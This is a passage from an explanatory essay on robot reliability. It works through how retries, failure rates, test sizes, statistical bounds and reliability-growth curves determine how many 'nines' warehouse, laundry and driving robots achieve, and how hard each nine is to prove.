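A robot that drops a fork can often pick it up and carry on. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the robot notices and can retry a fraction r of its failures. Call the chance that it eventually succeeds S. Either the first attempt works, or it fails in a way that the robot can retry, and the robot is back where it started:

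S = p + (1 − p) × r × S, which gives S = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

With p and r both at 0.9, S is 98.9 percent. The robot has gone from 1 nine per step to 1.96 without getting any better at grasping, and it makes only about 10 percent more attempts. Over the 40 steps of clearing a table, the difference is enormous:

| Share of failures the robot can retry | Success per step | Table cleared |
|---|---|---|
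| None | 90% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 99.89% | 95.7% |

When failures are rare, the failure rate after retries is close to (1 − p)(1 − r), so retrying 90 percent of failures (r = 0.9) adds about one nine of reliability, and retrying 99 percent adds about two. An engineer who can't improve a grasp can therefore still gain a nine by making the robot better at noticing when the grasp has failed.

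The formula assumes that each retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. Retries may be less likely to work, since a dropped cup could now be lying on its side, but even if every retry worked only half the time, the robot would still reach 98.2 percent. Objects that the robot can never pick up reduce the benefit of retries much more. Suppose that half of its failures come from glasses too transparent for it to see, which make up 5 percent of the objects. Retries don't help with those, so its success rate rises only to 94.5 percent.

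METR's results suggest that AI agents have a similar problem. Running GPT-5 again would have helped on the tasks it sometimes solved, but not on the third of tasks it failed every time. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and thought newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which repeated actions that hadn't worked.

A success rate may already include retries. If a supplier counts a step as successful when the third attempt works, a buyer who applies the retry formula to the supplier's rate counts the same recoveries twice.

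A retry can't fix every failure. The robot may break the glass, spill the soup or drop the fork behind the dishwasher. It may put away a dirty plate without noticing. It may also run out of time. The Xiaomi robot has a 76-second cycle, so a slow second attempt would hold up the line. These failures limit r. If one failed grasp in 20 breaks something, r can't exceed 0.95, and recovery can add at most about 1.3 nines.

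Recovery helps least where failures are most serious. A self-driving car can correct a bad lane change before it hits anything, but it can't undo a collision. Musk's target of eight nines is for avoiding injuries, which happen after every chance to recover has passed.

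## How often would a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time fail in a working day?

A robot that packs online orders and succeeds with 90 percent of items would fail about 132 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 3.6 minutes. At 99 percent it would fail about 13 times, and at 99.9 percent once or twice. A failure here means the robot's own retries haven't worked and a person has to help.

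The conversion needs the success rate p and the number of cycles per hour, where a cycle is one complete run through the job, such as packing one item:

failures per hour = cycles per hour × (1 − p)

The figures above assume 165 items an hour, the pace that RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* reports for packing robots made by Ultra, a New York startup. The website attributes the number to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, whose robot foundation model controls those robots. The number is second-hand but plausible. Ultra's throughput axis on a chart published by Physical Intelligence (2026) runs from 125 to 175 items an hour, and Material Handling Wholesaler's *AI-Powered Warehouse Robots Redefining Order Packing* says throughput can exceed 1,000 orders a shift, or 125 an hour over eight hours.

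| Success rate per item | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.5 | 3.6 minutes | 132 |
| 95% | 8.3 | 7.3 minutes | 66 |
| 99% | 1.65 | 36 minutes | 13 |
| 99.9% | 0.17 | 6 hours | 1.3 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 61 hours | 0.13 |

A faster robot fails more often per hour at the same success rate. In May 2026 Plus One Robotics livestreamed its parcel-handling system for eight hours and counted 19,784 picks, about 15 times the packing robot's pace (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). If 99.9 percent of those picks had succeeded, the system would have failed about 20 times, or once every 24 minutes. To run for six hours between failures, it would need a success rate of 99.993 percent, or 1.2 more nines than the packing robot.

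The average is of little use to someone who wants to leave the robot unattended overnight. At a 99.9 percent success rate, the packing robot has only a 27 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure. At 99.99 percent, the chance is 88 percent.

### How many robots can one person look after?

In every hour, each robot needs help for a number of minutes equal to its failures per hour times the minutes each failure takes. An attendant has 60 minutes to give, so:

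robots per attendant = 60 / (cycles per hour × (1 − p) × minutes per failure)

If a robot handles 165 items an hour and needs one minute of help per failure, a 90 percent success rate means 16.5 minutes of help an hour, so one person can serve about four robots. At 99 percent that person could serve 36 robots, and at 99.9 percent, 364.

| Success rate per item | 10 seconds per failure | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
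|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 robots | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 218 | 36 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 2,182 | 364 | 73 |

Cutting the time per failure from five minutes to 30 seconds therefore saves as much labour as adding a nine. In a March 2026 talk, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Bogle and Corpuz (2026), engineers at Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, ranked reducing the average recovery time above preventing failures. At Weave Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots, remote specialists need only 5 to 10 seconds for a typical correction, according to New Atlas.

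The numbers in the table are upper limits, because they assume that each failure begins just as the attendant finishes with the last one. Real failures come at random, so sometimes three robots stop at once and two of them have to wait. A standard queueing model with random failures and exponentially distributed help times averaging one minute gives a rough estimate of the lost output. With 36 robots at 99 percent, 4.3 would be stopped on average, and the fleet would lose 12 percent of its output. With 20 robots, one would be stopped on average, a loss of 5 percent. At 90 percent, four robots sharing an attendant would do only as much work as 2.6 robots that never stopped.

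Even this is optimistic, because attendants take breaks and, on site, have to walk to the robot. The model also assumes that robots fail independently, but a network outage or a new kind of packaging could stop a whole fleet at once. Bogle and Corpuz list dependence on the cloud as one way a single fault can spread widely.

### What a benchmark trial leaves out

Most published success rates come from trials in which a person puts the objects back in place before each attempt. If the robot jams a bag in trial 12, trial 13 starts with a fresh bag, so the jam counts as only one failure.

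Suppose a warehouse packing robot succeeds 99 percent of the time in trials, and at work each failure leaves a jammed bag that blocks its table until somebody clears it five minutes later. The robot works for 36 minutes on average, then waits for five, so it loses 12 percent of its output. At a 90 percent success rate, it would work for 3.6 minutes on average between five-minute stops and lose 58 percent.

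Trials also tend to use objects and lighting from the robot's training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed robot demonstrations in industry and homes and found that many appear to depend on controlled setups, a narrow range of objects and "heavy resets". It advises readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless its makers have tested this. Unfamiliar objects can cause most of a robot's failures. If one item in 20 is new to the packing robot and it succeeds with only 60 percent of those, its success rate falls from 99 to 97 percent, and its failures per shift rise from 13 to 39.

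Some failures at work have little to do with the robot's skill. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes companies in Japan, Switzerland and the United States controlling robots with its models, mostly over the internet, and reports that some had network problems. In a laboratory, the person running the trials could restart after a problem like that.

Trials are usually scored as a pass or a fail. As an article in The Robot Report points out, that score doesn't show why the robot failed, and the cause could be an object's colour, the wording of the instruction or a camera that someone had moved. The score also doesn't reflect how serious the failure would be, so a dropped T-shirt counts the same as a smashed glass.

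Trials can also make a robot look worse than it would be at work. A researcher may choose awkward objects on purpose, while a warehouse manager can arrange the workplace to suit the machine. Epoch AI gives this as a reason warehouse picking robots are already in commercial use.

A test that lasts a whole shift avoids some of these problems. In late 2026 the French startup Gobano Robotics said that its robot had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's throughput. The company regards the robot's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes as a core part of the system (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). The 99.5 percent therefore probably counts towels that took more than one try as successes, which is how a laundry would want to measure it.

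### Packing orders and folding laundry

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published two accounts of robots at work, written by the companies that run the robots. Ultra used Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model to pack real orders at a customer's warehouse for a full shift, and filmed it in one continuous shot. The robot worked with 96.4 percent autonomy, and Ultra's remote team stepped in when the model had trouble.

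Weave used the same model to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Clothes vary in size, fabric and shape, and one misplaced corner can spoil a fold. RoboHorizon, again citing Levine, reports an autonomy share of 92 percent. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's general training, before adapting the model to the task, remote specialists had to step in half as often per load, and the robot missed two or more grasps in a row 42 percent less often.

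A company can choose which shift to film, so these accounts don't show a typical day. They are better evidence about working days than resettable trials, though, because the robots were handling real orders and clothes at customers' sites. People still do much of the work around the robots. At Highline Commerce, a Brooklyn logistics company, Ultra's robots handle up to 30 percent of the process of getting an order from shelf to shipment, according to Robotics 24/7's *Logistics firms, robotics startups and D2C brands fuel retail tech hub boom*.

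It is tempting to treat 96.4 percent autonomy as a success rate, which would be 1.4 nines. But autonomy measures time and a success rate counts attempts. Physical Intelligence defines Weave's autonomy as a percentage of total time. If Ultra's figure uses the same definition and the shift lasted eight hours, people were helping for about 17 minutes, while the robot packed some 1,320 items at 165 an hour. The success rate then depends on how long each intervention took:

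| Length of each intervention | Interventions per shift | Success rate per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 104 | 92.1% |
| 1 minute | 17 | 98.7% |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 99.7% |

The same autonomy share is therefore compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.6 nines per item.

Autonomy can also rise without the robot getting better at packing. At half the speed and the same success rate, Ultra's robot would need help half as often, and its autonomy share would be about 98 percent. If a robot puts the wrong item in a box and nobody notices, that time still counts as autonomous.

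The autonomy share is more convenient for planning staffing levels, though, because it already accounts for the robot's speed and the length of each intervention. One person can serve at most 1 / (1 − autonomy share) robots, which is about 28 at 96.4 percent and 12 at 92 percent. Queues would lower both figures.

### How many nines does a job need?

Epoch AI thinks that a general-purpose robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. Its interviews with roboticists suggest that robots already moving goods in warehouses are over 99 percent reliable, possibly 99.9 percent. The warehouse figure describes what existing machines achieve, so it is only indirect evidence of what warehouses require.

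The amount of work explains part of the difference. A household that washes 30 garments a week would have to refold three if its robot folded 90 percent correctly, while the packing robot would leave 132 problems in a single shift. Epoch AI also argues that in a home, speed and reliability on each task matter less than the range of tasks the robot can do. A factory can stay the same for years, but a home changes whenever someone buys new pans or moves the furniture.

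The harm each failure does also matters. Gonzalez, in *The 99.9% Chasm*, an article for the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, says that people would get rid of a kitchen robot that spilled hot coffee on the carpet once in ten attempts. This doesn't really conflict with Epoch AI's 90 percent, because an untidy T-shirt takes a few seconds to fix, while a coffee stain might ruin a carpet. A robot serving one cup a day would spill 36 or 37 a year at 90 percent, about four at 99 percent, and one every two or three years at 99.9 percent.

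A simple formula puts these considerations together. Let B be the most that an operator can afford to lose to failures per item, d the chance that someone notices a failure in time, h the cost of helping when they do, and u the cost of a failure that nobody notices. The highest acceptable failure rate is:

1 − p = B / (d × h + (1 − d) × u)

Ultra's job advert *Robot Pilot* gives an estimate of the cost of help. It offers $65,000 to $90,000 a year to people who operate the company's robots in virtual reality, which is 54 to 75 cents a minute over 2,000 hours, before benefits. These pilots also develop new tasks, so people who only rescue stuck robots may earn less. Suppose that help costs 65 cents per failure, that sending a customer the wrong item costs $20, and that the company running the robots can afford to lose 2 cents per item. The last two figures are invented.

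| Failures noticed in time | Average cost per failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0.65 | 96.9% |
| 9 in 10 | $2.59 | 99.2% |
| Half | $10.33 | 99.8% |
| None | $20.00 | 99.9% |

The robot and the job are the same in every row, yet the requirement varies by 1.5 nines. An operator who can't improve the robot's packing could install a scale that catches boxes of the wrong weight.

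If failures differ a lot in cost, each failure mode needs its own limit. Gonzalez mentions a dropped 500-pound pallet, which he calls a liability and safety crisis. If one kind of failure costs $10,000, the same budget of 2 cents per item allows one such failure in 500,000 items, or 5.7 nines for that failure mode. A robot could meet that limit and still fumble one item in 50, because fumbles are a separate failure mode.

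Robot vendors usually give a single threshold for everything. In Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Nomagic's chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, calls 99.9 percent "the cost of being allowed in the building". Gonzalez defends the same number with a robot that makes 600 picks an hour and fails at 5 percent of them, which is 30 failures an hour. At 99.9 percent it would fail once every 100 minutes. (He also says that going from 90 to 99.9 percent cuts the error rate by a factor of 50. The right factor is 100, and 50 is correct for 95 percent.)

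Formic, which supplies robots to factories, has a stricter threshold of 99.98 percent. In *Formic's 99.98% Rule*, Brett recounts an example from the company's chief executive, Saman Farid, of a robot that performs 10,000 operations a day. At 98 percent it makes 200 mistakes, and at 99.98 percent it makes two. That is a good argument against 98 percent, but it doesn't explain why the ten mistakes a day at 99.9 percent would be too many. Another of Farid's rules may explain this. He says that a robot that is down for even ten minutes loses the customer, and ten mistakes would add up to ten minutes if each stopped the robot for a minute. Both companies sell reliability, so they have a commercial reason to set high thresholds.

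Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that the economics of automation often collapse if a person has to step in even once an hour. To stay within one failure an hour, the packing robot, at 165 items an hour, needs a success rate of 99.4 percent. Gonzalez's picking robot, at 600, needs 99.83 percent, and Plus One's system, at about 2,470, needs 99.96 percent. Much of the disagreement over the required success rate could therefore come from differences in speed.

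Ultra's shift suggests that Wulfmeier's limit of one intervention an hour doesn't apply to every robot. People were helping for 3.6 percent of the time, or about two minutes an hour. If each intervention took a minute, there were two an hour, yet Ultra says its robots are earning revenue. Remote help probably makes that rate workable, since nobody has to walk to the robot and one person can cover several sites. But Ultra hasn't shown that the robots earn more than they cost.

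The threshold applies to the whole system, so the learned policy can be less reliable. Nomagic admits that its newest models don't reach 99.9 percent alone, and claims that no other company's do at customers' sites. Nomagic surrounds its models with older, conventional software that catches errors and enforces safety rules. It says that using the new models in the situations where its robots most often got stuck roughly halved the interventions that the robots caused. That is a gain of only 0.3 nines, but it doubles the number of robots one person can look after.

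Remote help for a home robot can be affordable long before the robot is reliable. The research firm Sacra notes that Weave's labour costs rise with the number of interventions per task, and that customers can pay $450 a month for the robot. If a load takes an hour at the laundromat's 92 percent autonomy, a person helps for 4.8 minutes, which would cost $2.60 to $3.60 at Ultra's advertised salaries. Help with ten loads a month would cost less than a tenth of the subscription.

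New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*, from July 2026, says that both of Weave's home robots may still need a remote operator, and that a stranger looking through the cameras will probably remain a deal-breaker for some buyers. Those buyers need a robot that finishes whole loads alone. To do that for nine out of ten 30-garment loads, a robot needs a success rate of 99.65 percent per garment, by the product rule. Epoch AI doesn't say whether its 90 percent refers to garments or loads. If it refers to garments, the robot is about one and a half nines short of that rate.

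## How many trials does it take to prove another nine?

A buyer who needs a packing robot with a 99 percent success rate could test it on 299 items. If it packs them all successfully, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 99 percent. Each further nine takes about ten times as many successes in a row, so proving 99.99 percent takes almost 30,000.

To see where 299 comes from, suppose the robot's true success rate is exactly 99 percent. By the product rule, its chance of packing n items in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent when n reaches 299. A worse robot would have an even smaller chance. So either the robot is at least that good, or the buyer has seen something that happens less than one time in 20. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the success rate after any number of straight successes:

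lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for n gives the number of successes that a given rate p requires:

n = ln 0.05 / ln p ≈ 3 / (1 − p)

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln p is close to −(1 − p) when failures are rare.

If the robot fails once, the buyer needs a longer test. The question is then how likely a 99 percent robot is to fail at most once, and that chance is pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹. It takes 473 trials to fall below 5 percent, which is 58 percent more than a test with no failures. The table gives the total number of trials, including the failed ones:

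| Success rate to prove | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

To pass reliably, a robot also has to be much better than the rate the test is meant to prove. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9 percent would pass the 299-item test only 74 percent of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a rate of 99.965 percent, or about 3.5 nines. A longer test of 628 trials that allows up to two failures lowers that requirement to 99.82 percent.

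At 165 items an hour, the packing robot could finish the 2,995 trials needed to prove three nines in about 18 hours, and the 29,956 needed for four nines in about 182. If a person has to reset the scene and each trial takes two minutes, the same tests take about 100 and 1,000 hours.

### What GEN-1's unbroken runs prove

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot foundation model, and published films of robots repeating tasks many times "without intervention". The zero-failure bound gives these lower limits:

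| Task | Successes in a row | Lower limit on success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% | 1.5 |
| Packing phones | 100 | 97.0% | 1.5 |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.8% | 2.8 |

Only the block-packing run is long enough to prove two nines (99%). The other robots may be just as reliable, since 86 trials with no failures are compatible with any success rate of 99% or higher.

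Generalist reports success rates of 99 percent for the phones, boxes and vacuums, but doesn't give the number of trials or explain how it chose the runs. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99 percent would complete 200 attempts without a failure only 13 percent of the time, and would do so on each of two tasks less than 2 percent of the time. So either the true rates are above 99 percent, as the company says they are on several tasks, or the films show the best parts of longer sessions.

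The bound doesn't hold for a run picked as the best of several. A robot that folds 95 percent of shirts correctly has only a 1.2 percent chance of folding its first 86 correctly. But over 1,000 shirts, it has about a 43 percent chance of folding 86 in a row correctly at some point. If the run of 86 were the longest from ten separate attempts, the lower limit would fall from 96.6 to about 94 percent.

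Extending a test after a failure can also invalidate the bound. Testers can stop a first run with no failures whenever they like, because a 99 percent robot has a 5 percent chance of getting through its first 299 trials whatever they planned to do next. But suppose they see one failure and extend the test to 473 trials, the length at which the first table allows one failure, then see a second failure and extend it to 628. Each length is correct for a test planned at that length, but together they give the 99 percent robot three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5 to about 9 percent.

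Even a planned, honestly reported run is evidence only about the conditions tested, and a run "without intervention" could include a crooked fold that nobody stopped to correct.

### Telling two policies apart

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials than this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting, because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. A perfect score in 20 trials proves a success rate of at least 86 percent, which is less than one nine. A perfect score in 50 proves at least 94 percent, and 45 successes out of 50 prove at least about 80 percent.

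Researchers mostly use these trials to compare policies, which can take even more of them. A standard approximation for the number of trials of each policy is:

trials ≈ 6.2 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor of 6.2 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of declaring the new policy better when it isn't, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Telling an 80 percent policy from a 90 percent one takes about 150 trials of each. Telling 98 percent from 99 takes about 1,800, and telling 99.8 from 99.9 takes about 18,000. The better policy fails half as often in all three comparisons, but higher success rates require more trials because failures are rarer.

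Fifty trials per policy are too few to reliably distinguish a 98 percent success rate from a 99 percent one. The better policy would score higher 47 percent of the time, the two would tie 35 percent of the time, and the worse policy would score higher the other 18 percent.

With an ordinary statistical test, adding trials until a winner emerges has the same flaw as extending a run after a failure. Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP that avoids this flaw, so researchers can check the results after every pair of trials. They first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5 percent. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the planned trials, and a computer works out in advance which scores are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each point.

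In one of their experiments, a towel-folding policy succeeded 56 percent of the time after a short period of training and 92 percent after a longer one. The researchers had run 50 trials of each version, but STEP needed only 19 to 23 to detect the difference. Smaller gaps were much harder to detect. Of two robot foundation models, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 percent of trials and OpenVLA in 76 percent. After 100 trials of each, none of the tests, including STEP, could determine which was better. If those were the true rates, researchers would need to allow for up to 500 trials of each.

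A much larger study by Toyota Research Institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. Before each trial they matched the scene to a reference picture, so that every policy started from nearly the same position. The team spread the real trials over many combinations of task, policy and conditions, with 50 for each. If all 1,800 had been successes by one policy at one task, they would have proved a success rate of 99.8 percent. The team also made the tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates of around 50 percent, so that differences between policies would show.

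To check the team's scoring, a separate group rescored about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.31 percent of them. A robot with two nines fails in only 1 percent of trials, so scoring errors at that rate could hide its failures or add false ones. A closed box is easier to judge than a properly sliced apple, but anyone who claims three nines needs a scorer who makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand trials.

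### When the test would take centuries

Some machines need so many nines that nobody can test for them before release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered civil aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They asked what someone with no earlier opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. If its failure rate is constant, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

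t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so the observer should give the system even odds of lasting as long again. By the same rule, GEN-1's 1,800 blocks would give it even odds of packing another 1,800 without a failure. An observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, before giving a system even odds of a billion more.

People have opinions about a machine before testing it, based on similar machines or on how engineers built this one. But Littlewood and Strigini found that these opinions then mostly determine the conclusion. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a machine has even odds of surviving a million hours, an observer has to more or less believe it before the test starts.

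*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation for cars. It applies the zero-failure bound, with each mile as a trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

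| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the first row are minimums because they assume no failures. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The American death rate, which serves as the benchmark, has also fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The Standard reported in July 2026 that Tesla had driven 380,000 paid miles without a safety monitor, about a quarter of the smallest figure in the table. Proving Musk's target of eight nines per mile would take about 300 million miles without an injury.

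Testers can instead prove a claim about crashes with a few million miles and then argue that a car with fewer crashes probably kills fewer people. That may well be true, but it is an assumption that the crash data don't test.

Engineers can also reduce the number of nines they need from one component by adding a separate safety mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure per 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. Similarly, a robot maker could pair a policy that makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 attempts with a separate safety system that misses one dangerous move in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous move gets through once in a million attempts, and the maker can test each part with about 3,000 trials instead of 3 million.

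The weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same job, combining the programs improved reliability much less than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard and both programs tend to fail on them. A safety system may likewise fail to detect a glass that the policy misses, particularly if both use the same camera.

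### Starting again after an update

All these bounds apply to one version of the software. When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. To be confident that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

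Trials run before a policy update still provide some evidence about the updated policy. Suppose a robot packs 2,995 items without a failure, and its maker then updates the policy. The maker thinks there is a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) that the update has added a failure mode that affects one item in 100. A robot with that fault would pack 239 items without a failure only 9 percent of the time, so if the updated robot does so, the chance that it has the fault falls to 1 percent. For a fault that affects one item in 1,000, the same check takes about 2,400 items, or about 80 percent as many as the original test.

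Learned policies make this problem worse, because retraining can change how a robot behaves on every task at once. In the Toyota study, policies that started from a large pretrained model did better overall than policies trained from scratch. But on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the pretrained policy succeeded in only 33.5 percent of runs, well below the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of the 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. A company that switched to the pretrained policy because of its better average would have made that task less reliable.

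After finishing its evaluation, the Toyota team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the real results still describe the models with the error. The team instead ran a smaller simulated experiment with a corrected model, which differed little from the original in familiar conditions and did better in unfamiliar ones.

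The faster a company's machines produce trials, the more often it can repeat a proof. Twenty packing robots could handle the 2,995 items needed to prove three nines in under an hour, and the 29,956 needed for four nines in about nine hours, so a warehouse could retest after every update. The hundred cars in the RAND calculation would need another 12.5 years for each new version. The march of nines is therefore much easier to measure in a warehouse than on the road, as long as the test uses a representative mix of items.

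### What simulation can replace

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, so simulation is the obvious way to repeat a test after each update. Engineers can run the old and new policies from identical starting positions thousands of times, and catch a problem like the cup before it reaches a real robot. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubt then shifts from the number of trials to the simulator, and to whether the scoring program recognises a failure.

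Toyota's results show both problems. On two tasks, every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation, although the team had expected the opposite. Scoring was the likely cause for one task, turning a mug the right way up, because the simulator stopped each run after a fixed time while the person running the real robot let it finish. When the team cut the real runs off at the same point, the real robot's success rate was similarly low. The team had not found the explanation for the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table.

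A simulator also can't reveal a failure mode that nobody built into it, such as a network fault or a new kind of bag that jams. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator omits a real problem affecting one item in 100. A million simulated successes wouldn't change that 10 percent, because the problem can't occur in the simulator. Handling 239 real items without a failure would cut the chance to 1 percent, by the same calculation as for the update.

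Real trials of this kind are much harder to get for cars. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and tests of specific scenarios alongside road driving, but expected uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale. They therefore proposed pilot schemes in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in.

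## Does each nine take the same amount of work?

It depends on what counts as work. In past engineering programmes, each extra nine seems to have required at least 40 times as much total testing, and often several hundred times as much. But a company with a fast-growing fleet can collect experience quickly enough to gain nines at a steady pace, and its engineers' workload may grow much less than the testing does.

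Karpathy told Patel that each nine takes the same amount of work, while Kelly reports in The Technium a version in which each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. Generalist, the company behind GEN-1, argues that nines take less work as general-purpose models improve.

Suppose that taking a robot from 90 to 99 percent success cost $1 million (an invented figure). If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, reaching 99.999 percent costs another $3 million. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, it costs another $1.11 billion. In its argument, Generalist doesn't estimate the cost of the next nine on the same task. It predicts that going from 90 to 99 percent will cost less on the next task, and less again with the next model.

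On the phone, box and vacuum tasks where Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99 percent success, a model that learned each task from scratch averaged 19 percent, and GEN-0, the company's model from five months earlier, averaged 64 percent. Generalist doesn't report nines, but these rates convert to about 0.1 nines for the model trained from scratch, 0.4 for GEN-0 and 2 for GEN-1. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task, and in some tests it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data.

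These results support the view that nines up to 99 percent can take less work. They don't measure the work needed to reach 99.9, and Generalist says that some tasks it tried fell short of 99 percent and that others would need more than 99 to be useful. The hour of robot data also excludes the half a million hours of recordings, mostly of people handling objects, used to train the shared model. Divided among ten tasks, those recordings come to 50,000 hours per task, and among 10,000 tasks, 50 hours. So the data needed per task can fall while the total keeps rising.

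### What reliability tests have measured

In 1964 an engineer named J. T. Duane studied machines whose makers fixed faults as testing exposed them. He plotted the average time between failures against the total test time, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. The American standards institute NIST says in NIST's *Duane plots* that many other engineers have since found the same. A straight line on this kind of plot means that the failure rate follows a power law:

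failure rate ∝ T^(−a)

T is the exposure, meaning the total hours, miles or attempts that the machine has run so far, and a is the slope of the line. To cut the failure rate to a tenth, the exposure has to grow by a factor of:

10^(1/a)

With a = 0.5, the factor is 100. If the order-packing robot reached 99 percent success after 1,000 hours of work, it would reach 99.9 percent after 100,000. One robot running day and night would take more than 11 years to work that many hours, but 100 robots could complete them in six weeks.

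Duane thought that 0.5 could serve as a universal value. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, the American military's handbook on reliability growth, calls this unrealistic and gives historical averages of 0.34 for systems that run for hours or miles and 0.46 for missiles. (It prints the missile average as .046, but the median beside it is 0.47, so this must be a misprint.) A small difference in the slope has a huge effect on the testing required:

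| Historical slope | a | Total exposure per nine grows by | Total failures seen per nine grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, fastest growth | 0.64 | 37 times | 3.7 times |
| Duane's typical value | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Missiles, average | 0.46 | 150 | 15 |
| Hours or miles, average | 0.34 | 870 | 87 |
| Hours or miles, slowest growth | 0.23 | 22,000 | 2,200 |

The last column is always a tenth of the one before it, because the machine runs for longer but fails a tenth as often. At a = 0.5, engineers see ten times as many failures for each added nine. If most of their work is diagnosing failures one by one, that matches the tenfold claim Kelly reports.

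In a NIST example, a 1,500-hour test produced eight failures, the first after 33 hours and the last after 1,499. The average time between failures was 187.5 hours, but the machine was improving during the test. With a fitted slope of 0.437, the time between failures at the end was 187.5 / (1 − 0.437), or 333 hours, under the power law. If the same trend continued, reaching 3,330 hours between failures would take about 291,000 hours of testing, or 33 years, and about 155 failures.

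The 33-year figure is only a rough estimate, because the slope comes from just eight failures and the power law has mostly been used to predict much smaller gains. In the handbook's historical data, systems' initial time between failures averaged 30 percent of its mature value, so they gained only about half a nine. The largest gain in the reported range was 0.8 nines. Using these slopes to predict three or four more nines means extrapolating far beyond that range, and from conventional equipment to learned policies.

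The slope also depends on how well the engineers work. NIST's rule of thumb is that it lies between 0.3, for a minimally effective effort, and 0.6, close to the best anyone achieves. At 0.3, a team would need about 2,150 times the exposure to reach the next nine, and at 0.6 about 46 times.

### The long tail of failure modes

One explanation for why reliability follows a power law is that machines have a long tail of failure modes. A few are common, and many others are each rare but together cause a lot of failures. Engineers see and fix the common ones first, so each later fix removes a rarer problem and improves the machine less.

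Suppose that the second most common failure mode is 1/2^s as frequent as the most common one, the third 1/3^s as frequent, and so on. The number s describes how quickly the frequencies fall. If engineers fix the modes in order of frequency, the share of failures left after K fixes is roughly proportional to K^(1 − s), as long as s is above 1. To gain one nine, they have to multiply the number of fixes by:

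10^(1/(s − 1))

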